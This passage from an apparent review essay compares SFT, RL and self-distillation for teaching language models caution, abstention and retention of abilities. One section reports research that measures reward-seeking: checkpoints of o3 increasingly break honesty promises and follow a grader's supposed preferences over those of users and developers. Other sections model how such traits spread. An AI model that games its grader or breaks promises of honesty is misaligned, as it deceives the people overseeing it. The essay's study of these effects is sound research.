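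If the analogy holds, a reason to abstain, such as a missing number, a false premise or an outdated fact, would correspond to a method. An SFT student would need many examples of each reason, while an RL student would still need questions in which each reason appears. This is a prediction, because Hou and colleagues tested only reasoning.

### Why RL forgets less

Training can also make a student do badly on unfamiliar tasks by damaging abilities it already had. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) measured this damage by training Qwen2.5 3B Instruct separately on maths, science questions and tool use. They ran SFT and RL with dozens of settings and compared students that had learned the new task equally well. RL left scores on unrelated tests almost unchanged, even without a drift penalty, while SFT often lowered them substantially.

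The best predictor of forgetting was how far the student's answers on the new task had moved from the starting model's, measured by KL divergence. This measure explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models.

Under certain conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the solution closest to the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi} \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \quad \text{among policies that always earn the reward}.$$

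Suppose a student faces a question with no answer. It invents one 80% of the time, writes "The question doesn't say" 15% of the time and writes "I don't know" almost 5% of the time. If every abstention earns the reward, the solution closest to the original student removes the inventions and keeps the other responses in proportion, at about 75% and 25%. Its divergence from the original student is 1.6. If an SFT teacher instead always writes "Insufficient information", which the student originally wrote 0.1% of the time, copying the teacher exactly gives a divergence of 6.9, although both trained students abstain every time.

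This result assumes that RL preserves the proportions among rewarded responses. Wang and colleagues' analysis predicts that common responses will displace rare ones, so a student actually trained with RL may lose some of the original variety in its responses.

Shenfeld and colleagues also separated the effect of using the student's own outputs from the effect of learning from mistakes. They compared four methods on the science questions:

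| | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| **The student's own answers** | RL that ignores wrong answers | GRPO |
| **Answers from elsewhere** | SFT | SimPO, a form of preference training |

Both methods in the top row caused less forgetting than either method in the bottom row. Learning from wrong answers made little difference, contrary to a concurrent explanation by Lai and colleagues. In the image experiment, SFT on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than RL, and SFT on an RL student's outputs caused about as little as RL did. The source of the training outputs therefore matters because it affects how much the student has to change.

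These results help explain why RL students often keep answering questions on which SFT students abstain, such as the school maths problems that Wei and colleagues' R-Tuning student declined to answer.

However, staying close to the starting model helps only to preserve behaviour that was already good, which is different from spreading new caution. In Wei and colleagues' work, SFT on the starting model's own reasoning preserved maths ability but taught little caution. The hallucination-tax experiments show that RL can remove caution a model already has.

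### Five methods and a test of nonsense questions

In *Dense, on-policy, or both?*, a post from the AI company Baseten, Kirkby and O'Neill (2026) tested a cautious trait while varying both whose outputs the student trained on and how detailed the feedback was. The student, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, trained on prompts about violence, incitement and privacy violations. It learned from a teacher or judge that was shown a shortened version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its model to behave, but the student never saw the document itself.

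The test came from BullshitBench, a set of questions that sound professional but make no sense. In one, developers accept 64% of an AI tool's code suggestions, and the figure rises by 8 points each quarter. The user concludes that acceptance will soon reach 100% and asks how to reorganise code review when it does. Disputing the premise is a good response, and it counts as abstention here.

Kirkby and O'Neill used 50 of these questions and rewrote another 50 to make sense, so that a student couldn't succeed by rejecting every question. The rewritten version of the example asks when the acceptance rate is likely to level off. Three judges scored each response to the nonsense questions.

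The researchers compared five methods:

- **Iterative SFT with an outside judge.** The student answered each prompt, and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 criticised the answer. The student revised it for up to three rounds, then trained on the result.
- **Iterative SFT without an outside judge.** This was the same process, with the 4-billion-parameter model in every role.
- **RL.** Sonnet 4.6 scored four answers to each prompt for correctness and tone, and GRPO favoured the better ones.
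- **Off-policy self-distillation.** A copy of the model that could see the constitution wrote the answers, and the student learned from its token probabilities.
- **On-policy self-distillation.** The student wrote the answers, and the copy that could see the constitution graded every token.

Only on-policy self-distillation made the student better at rejecting nonsense, enough to match Google's Gemini 3 Pro on this test. On the sensible questions, every method except iterative SFT with an outside judge left the student about as helpful as before, with no false refusals. The improved student therefore wasn't just rejecting questions indiscriminately.

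The comparison between the two kinds of self-distillation is the most informative because they used the same constitution, teacher and type of feedback, but differed in who wrote the answers. Their results suggest that training on the student's own text can help caution spread to a new subject, as well as protect old abilities.

Kirkby and O'Neill conclude that the student needs both its own text and detailed feedback. The evidence that it needs detailed feedback is weaker, because the RL student also used a different judge and trained for 300 steps instead of 150. Iterative SFT without an outside judge also used text the student had written and gave a target for every token, but it didn't help. That student trained on finished, revised answers, whereas the self-distilled student got feedback on its first attempts, including the words it should have avoided. This difference may matter more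 than how many tokens receive feedback.

The experiment is also small, with one model and 50 questions of each kind. If a student rejects half of 50 nonsense questions, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. The post doesn't describe a student whose teacher read an unrelated document, so the constitution's content may not have caused the improvement. The researchers say they can't tell whether the student learned to recognise false premises.

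Li and Gu's payphone experiment, which also used on-policy self-distillation, gives some independent support for the positive result. Restoring the missing rate removed the effect, so the content of the training mattered. In both experiments, though, the right response was the same for any model, so neither shows that this kind of training would teach a student to abstain on the particular facts it lacks.

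### What RL may teach instead of caution

When behaviour learned through RL does carry over, it may not be the behaviour the developer wanted. A student may abstain because it lacks the answer or because it predicts that a grader will reward abstention, and its behaviour in training can be the same either way. If it later predicts that a grader will reward guesses, it will keep abstaining only in the first case.

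Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the second tendency reward-seeking. They measure how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards:

1. Researchers write two sets of invented documents. In one, the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed.
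2. They fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
3. They give both copies a task that can be completed only by breaking a promise to be honest.
4. They compare how often the two copies break the promise.

The researchers used fine-tuning because a model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during RL for capabilities, before any safety training.

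| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Before it had read any documents, the later version also broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. Across 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, the model's choices changed little over the run.

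This evidence comes from one training run, and the result doesn't seem to be universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues' comparison of earlier and later versions also doesn't show whether SFT on the same tasks would have had a similar effect.

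### How a trait can spread without its own reward

RL can strengthen a trait that no one rewards directly, if responses with that trait tend to score better. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in the average level of a trait $z$ after one update is

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \text{Cov}(w, z),$$

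where $w$ is the factor by which training multiplies each response's probability.

Suppose half of a student's answers check the working. Those answers are right 70% of the time, and the others 50%. If an update makes each right answer 10% more likely, each wrong answer becomes 15% less likely, because the probabilities must add up to one. The share of answers that check the working then rises from 50% to 51.25%, although the reward depended only on the final answer. In simulations with a small, fixed set of possible responses, the equation closely matched such changes.

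Reinforcement could make hedges more or less common. If a student hedges mostly before wrong answers, a right-or-wrong reward will make hedging rarer, even though hedges are useful to the reader. Checks that improve the answer should become more common. This fits the slight increase in doubt words that Kim and colleagues saw during ordinary RL, but their experiment didn't test this explanation.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) offers a broader framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers checked it on several RL set-ups and models.

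An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, uses a simplified mathematical model to predict that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

Suppose a student makes 1,000 attempts at each kind of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets 1,000 chances to improve, however many kinds there are. A general strategy, such as working out what the grader wants, gets 100,000 chances if training covers 100 kinds.

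The prediction depends on reward-seeking helping the student on average and transferring between tasks at least as well as specialised skills do. One commenter objected that the model ignores how hard each skill is to learn, and added that arithmetic is also useful across many tasks but is not a form of reward-seeking.

The comment about arithmetic matters for caution because checking whether a question can be answered is also a general strategy, so varied training could favour it too, provided that most of the tasks reward it. If nearly all of them reward only right answers, the model is more likely to learn guessing as its general strategy.

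None of these studies tested abstention or hedging. Højmark and colleagues' method could test them using two sets of documents, one in which the grader rewards guesses and one in which it rewards admitting ignorance. If a student's caution depended on its own knowledge, the student would abstain on much the same questions with either set.

Developers can also reward the trait itself. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated OpenAI research that used realistic scenarios to reward traits such as truthfulness and openness about a model's own thinking. RL improved these traits in GPT-OSS-20B, including in subjects left out of training, and made them more resistant to prompts that assign the model a harmful persona. The effects were much weaker in other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data weren't good enough for those models and that newer models had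 less room to improve.
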